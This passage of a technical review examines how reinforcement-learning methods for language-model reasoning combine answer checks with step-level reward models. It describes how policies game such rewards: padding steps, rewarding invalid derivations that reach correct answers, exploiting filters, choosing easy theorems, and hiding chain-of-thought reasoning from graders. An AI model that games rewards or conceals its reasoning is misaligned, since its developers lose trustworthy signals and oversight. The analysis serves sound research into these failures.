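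In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025), Jia, Rakhlin and Xie argue that a learner can get nearly the same information from final results as from step labels. They compare two datasets of the same attempts, one with a reward for every step and the other with only the total reward for each attempt. They prove that learning from totals requires more data by at most a factor that is polynomial in the number of steps, $H$. That factor could still be large, since $H^2$ is polynomial and equals 10,000 for 100 steps.

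The proof also assumes that the data cover what a good policy would do. Let $d^{\pi}(s,a)$ be the probability that policy $\pi$ reaches state $s$ and takes action $a$ there, and let $d^{\mathrm{ref}}(s,a)$ be the same probability for the policy that produced the data. The amount of data needed grows with

$$C = \max_{s,a} \frac{d^{\pi}(s,a)}{d^{\mathrm{ref}}(s,a)}.$$

In a maze, many routes pass through the same square, so $C$ can stay small even if the data contain few complete routes like those of the better policy. This doesn't work for text if the state is everything written so far, because two texts that differ can never lead to the same state. Suppose the better policy is twice as likely as the old one to take each of 20 steps in a solution. It is then $2^{20}$, or about a million, times as likely to produce the whole solution. The theorem still holds, but it no longer guarantees that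 a modest amount of data is enough.

The assumption that matters most for unsound reasoning is that the outcome reward equals the sum of the step rewards. If the true reward deducts a point for striking out the sixes, the total must include that deduction, but an answer checker doesn't make it. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie therefore show that a learner doesn't need to know where points were lost if the total is right, but they don't show that checking the answer can replace judging the reasoning.

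Their paper also connects the two kinds of reward. If a developer can sample continuations, the advantage function of any policy can serve as an optimal process reward. The advantage of a step is how much it changes that policy's expected result, so this reward works like potential-based shaping with the expected result as the potential. Like the answer checker, it can reward an unsound step that leads to a correct answer. For example, if a policy has a 0.9 chance of success after writing 16/64, striking out the sixes to get 1/4 is invalid but raises that chance to 1, so the step earns 0.1.

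### Adding the two rewards

The simplest combination is a weighted sum, in which enough of one reward can always make up for a lack of the other. Li and colleagues weight format, accuracy and step scores in the ratio 1:4:3. Their formula for combining step scores favours short chains, and reduces to $p/\ln(n+e)$ if all $n$ steps score $p$. With $p = 0.9$, a one-step response gets 0.69 and a ten-step response gets 0.35. After multiplying by the weight of 3, the short response has an advantage of about 1 point, a quarter of the reward for a right answer. On a problem that the policy would solve less than 25% of the time in ten steps, it would earn more by writing one safe sentence and guessing. Their model still improved from 28.7% to 36.7% on AIME 2024, so the incentive to guess evidently did not dominate in that run.

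Ye, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, tested another weighted sum, adding the average step score to the answer reward. Responses kept getting longer and lost their variety. They conclude that the policy had learned to write wordy, repetitive steps to raise its average. All three models they tried ended up less accurate than when trained on the answer reward alone.

*Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Rezaei Ravari, Lehmann and Vahdati, 2026) still adds process rewards to outcome rewards, but limits what wrong answers can gain. For each problem, it subtracts the average process score of the wrong responses from each one's score. In one example, the policy had to find the largest value of a fraction with four variables. It assumed all four were equal and got 3/4, while the right answer is about 0.81. The argument was orderly and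 scored 0.736, but the wrong responses to that problem averaged 0.643, so this one kept a bonus of only 0.093.

A 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 74.9% on MATH-500 with this correction and 67.8% without it, which is below the 68.4% to 69.7% scored by models trained on answers alone. The subtraction changes what the policy learns, because it removes a flat bonus that went only to wrong responses and made wrong answers more likely. Rezaei Ravari and colleagues claim that it only reduces noise and leaves the average update unchanged, but that would be true only if the same constant were subtracted from every response's reward.

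The correction doesn't change the rewards for right answers, so a polished but invalid solution that reaches the right answer can still earn more than a plain valid one. Wrong responses with above-average scores also keep a bonus, and when every response is wrong, which ones training favours depends only on the process scores.

*BoT-GRPO* (2026) also keeps the outcome as the larger part of the reward. In its maths version, every step after an error scores zero. This stops a policy from earning points for tidy work built on a mistake, but the policy also earns none for noticing and correcting the mistake.

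### Step scores as a filter

Ye and colleagues' own method, PROF, doesn't pay for step scores at all. It uses them to decide which responses the policy learns from:

1. The policy writes more responses than training needs, for example 16 when it needs 8.
2. The answer checker sorts them into right and wrong.
3. A PRM scores each response by its average step score, with a deduction for having only one step or too many.
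4. PROF keeps the right responses with the highest scores. It picks wrong responses at random in one version, and by their scores in another.
5. The policy trains on the remaining responses with the answer reward alone.

The number of right and wrong responses it keeps is as equal as possible. (The published formula would keep the wrong responses with the highest step scores, while the abstract describes keeping those with weak ones.)

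To test the filter, Ye and colleagues had Claude check the reasoning behind correct answers from the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Claude judged it flawed in 26.28% of them. Dropping the lowest-scoring half removed 65.88% of the flawed solutions, compared with about 50% if half had been dropped at random. The filter must also have removed about 44% of the sound solutions, and 18% of the solutions it kept were still flawed, so it reduces the share of flawed reasoning but is far from a test of validity.

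| Starting model | Answer check | Step scores added | Filter, right answers only | Filter, right and wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 37.2% | 35.3% | 40.2% | 39.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.9% | 47.3% | 50.6% | 51.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 23.6% | 15.7% | 25.4% | 22.7% |

The table gives average accuracy on five maths benchmarks. Filtering only the right answers raised the average for all three models, by 0.7 to 3 points. A smaller PRM worked almost as well for the 7-billion-parameter model, which averaged 51.0%.

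The evidence that reasoning improved is weaker. After training, Claude found flaws in the reasoning behind 8% of right answers from the model trained on answers and 6% from the model trained with the filter. If the audit covered 500 right answers from each model, this difference could easily be due to chance. The drop from 26% to 8% under the plain answer reward is larger, and it supports Wen and colleagues' claim that such training favours valid reasoning. But those two rates come from different sets of problems, and the trained model may also have become better at writing solutions that Claude accepts.

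PROF helps least on problems the policy rarely solves. If 12 of 16 responses are correct and training needs 8, the filter keeps the 4 correct ones with the best reasoning. If only 3 are correct, it keeps all of them, however bad their reasoning. Miracle Steps and lucky coincidences are likely to produce a larger share of the correct answers on these problems.

A policy can also learn to exploit a filter gradually. Suppose the PRM ranks one polished kind of invalid solution above everything else, and that kind makes up 1% of the solutions that reach the right answer. Keeping the top-ranked half raises its share to 2%. If the policy learns to match what it trains on, the share reaches 64% after six rounds. Ye and colleagues didn't see such a collapse in their runs, and the answer check at least ensures that any invalid solutions it keeps end in the right answer.

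### Step scores when every answer is wrong

Agrawal and colleagues propose VeriGate, which uses the PRM only when every response in a group fails. If any response is correct, the reward comes only from the answer check. GRPO can't learn from the answer check when all the responses fail, because they all earn the same reward. If a policy solves a problem 5% of the time, eight attempts all fail in 66% of cases. Their 1.5-billion-parameter model failed every attempt on 45.6% of MATH problems before training and on 39.9% after one pass through the data.

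In a failed group, a step's credit is its own score plus the scores of all later steps. VeriGate then subtracts the group's average credit and divides by the standard deviation. The table shows the 1.5-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on six benchmarks, calculated from the published scores.

| Training signal | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| PRM alone, product of step scores | 10.0% |
| PRM alone, VeriGate's credit rule | 21.7% |
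| Answer check, GRPO | 24.8% |
| VeriGate without credit for later steps | 25.3% |
| Answer check, Dr. GRPO | 26.6% |
| Product of step scores, only when all fail | 26.7% |
| VeriGate | 27.8% |

Restricting the PRM to failed groups made the largest difference. Even the product of step scores, which ruined the policy when used alone, did no harm when the answer check took precedence. VeriGate's lead is modest. Agrawal and colleagues report average relative gains over GRPO of about 20% for this model and 12% for one with 7 billion parameters, but in percentage points the gains are 3.0 and 1.6. AIME 2024 accounts for 70% of the larger model's average relative gain, because the model solved three of the 30 problems there instead of two. For the smaller model, VeriGate's gain over Dr. GRPO, which needs no PRM, was 1.2 points.

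Step scores seem to contain useful information about failed attempts. When Agrawal and colleagues trained only on 2,969 MATH problems that the small model had failed every time, VeriGate reached 35.0% on MATH-500 and the answer check reached 20.0%. Some of that gap may come from damage caused by training on answers that almost never earned a reward. Both scores are below the 39.8% that GRPO reached on the full set.

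The remaining exploit is to write wrong answers that the PRM scores highly, and longer ones have an advantage. If one failed attempt has 5 steps and another has 10, and every step scores 0.5, their opening steps earn credits of 2.5 and 5.0. The average credit over all 15 steps is 2.33. Before scaling, the short attempt's opening step is therefore 0.17 above average and the long one's is 2.67 above, even though every step has the same score.

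Agrawal and colleagues prove that adding the same constant to every credit in a group doesn't affect their method, but this protects the method less than they suggest. If a style raises every step's score by 0.1, it raises a step's credit by 0.1 for each step still to come, so the increase varies between steps. If only some responses in the group use that style, training will favour them. The policy has less to gain from this than under a PRM alone, because the answer check still determines which responses training favours when some attempts succeed and others fail.

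VeriGate doesn't address flawed-correct solutions at all. Once a group contains a right answer, every right answer in it earns the same reward.

### Paying for reasoning only when the code works

Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ReCode*, a method they first called Posterior-GRPO, work on the solutions that VeriGate leaves alone. Their policy writes its reasoning and then a program. The program earns 1 point if it passes every test and nothing otherwise, with another point for correct format. A learned reward model scores the reasoning from 0 to 1, but the policy receives this score only if the program passes:

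$$R = R_{\text{format}} + R_{\text{tests}} + \mathbb{1}[R_{\text{tests}} = 1]\; R_{\text{reasoning}}.$$

$\mathbb{1}$ is 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. Even when all the programs in a group pass, this reward can be higher for the better reasoning.

To train the reward model, Fan, Zhang and colleagues had a language model write reasoning for programming problems, then produce improved and deliberately damaged versions. The damage included false facts, gaps in the logic and redundant steps, so the reward model was trained, to some extent, to score padding lower.

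A 7-billion-parameter model averaged 50.4% on programming benchmarks before training, 54.9% after training with a reward only for passing tests, and 58.5% when a score for its reasoning was added to that reward. On LiveCodeBench, one of these benchmarks, the model trained with the reasoning score also wrote 23.4% fewer tokens than the one trained on tests alone. The reasoning score counted only if the program passed every test. When the researchers counted it whether or not the program worked, the score rose to nearly 1.0 within 50 steps while performance stagnated. Scaling the score by the share of tests passed also produced worse results than requiring the program to pass them all.

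On 219 pairs of sound and flawed reasoning that people had checked, the reward model picked the sound one only 62.6% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Fan, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a program can pass its tests even if the reasoning behind it is flawed. That flawed reasoning can then earn a bonus on top of the full test reward. Unlike a reward for the answer alone, the bonus can raise or lower the ratio of valid to invalid solutions, depending on which ones the reward model overrates.

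The strict rule ensures that no failing program earns more than a passing one with correct format, but it doesn't guarantee that training favours the more accurate approach. Suppose one approach passes 90% of the time with a reasoning score of 0.2, and another passes 60% of the time with a score of 1. Leaving format aside, the average rewards are 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08 and 0.6 × 2 = 1.20, so training would favour the less accurate one. Making the reasoning bonus a tenth as large would prevent this, because the averages would then be 0.92 and 0.66.

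The next table shows what decides between responses to one problem under each method, leaving format rewards aside.

| Responses to one problem | Answer check | PROF | VeriGate | ReCode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All wrong | nothing | nothing | step scores | nothing |
| Some right | answers | answers, after filtering | answers | answers, then reasoning scores |
| All right | nothing | nothing | nothing | reasoning scores |

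A developer could use VeriGate's rule for the top row and ReCode's for the bottom one. Both would still depend on a learned grader where checking answers isn't enough, so better rules for combining scores don't remove the need for better graders. PURE's mixture, which checks answers on a tenth of the problems, relies even more on the PRM. The bonuses for sufficient or causally important reasoning are less strict than ReCode's, because responses with wrong answers can earn them too.

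### Steps that a program can check

Developers can avoid using a learned grader if a program can check the steps. *The Imitation Game* (2026) generates training problems from code, records values at checkpoints as the code runs, and rewards the policy for matching them. In its experiments, this method scored 5.0 points above the baseline on general reasoning and 3.8 on maths, and did better than two learned PRMs. The paper calls the reward signals "perfectly accurate", which is fair for the values, but the rewards don't check the logic that produced them. A policy could match a checkpoint of 1/4 by striking out the sixes in 16/64.

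A proof assistant such as Lean checks the logic as well. The theorem and its proof are written in a formal language, and a small program called the kernel checks that each inference follows from the rules. Lean wouldn't accept "strike out any digit that appears above and below the line" as a general rule without a proof, and no valid proof is possible because 26/64 is a counterexample. Padding can't make a bad proof pass. A developer still has to reject proofs that add new axioms or use the placeholder Lean permits for unfinished parts.

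The kernel can't check whether the theorem expresses the intended question. In Lean, division of natural numbers rounds down. If a statement about the marbles uses natural numbers, then 16/64, 1/4 and 1/3 are all 0, and Lean will accept a proof that 16/64 = 1/3. With rational numbers it would not. A statement can also contain contradictory assumptions, from which any conclusion follows. A policy rewarded for proving such statements would learn to exploit their mistakes. If the policy writes the statements itself, it could also learn to choose easy ones. A human grader or a language-model judge must therefore still compare each formal statement with the original question, although reading one statement is much easier than checking a long proof.

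A checked proof also reveals little about the informal reasoning before it. A policy can write pages of confused thought, find a proof by trial and error, and earn full reward.

Most reasoning can't take this form. No existing formal language captures whether a diagnosis follows from a patient's symptoms, or whether a policy will have the effects its supporters expect. Stuhlmüller and Byun wanted process supervision for similar tasks, because nobody can check their outcomes soon enough.

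### Keeping graders away from the chain of thought

All the combinations described here that use learned graders let a grader read the policy's reasoning. Penalising what a model writes in its chain of thought can teach it to hide its reasoning instead of changing it, which is a separate risk from padding and false steps.

OpenAI now avoids this by keeping the chain of thought hidden from its automated graders, as it states in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026). That is a marked change of emphasis from 2023, when the company presented rewards for each reasoning step as a benefit for alignment.

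The drawback is that unsound reasoning in the chain of thought goes uncorrected unless it affects what the graders see. A model can strike out the sixes, or recall an answer and invent a derivation, without losing any reward. A developer that follows this practice can't apply PROF, VeriGate or ReCode's reasoning reward to the chain of thought.

A developer can ask the model to write out a solution after it has finished thinking, and grade that solution. DeepSeekMath-V2's verifier grades proofs this way. Readers then get an argument that a grader has examined, though the model may have reached its answer through different reasoning.
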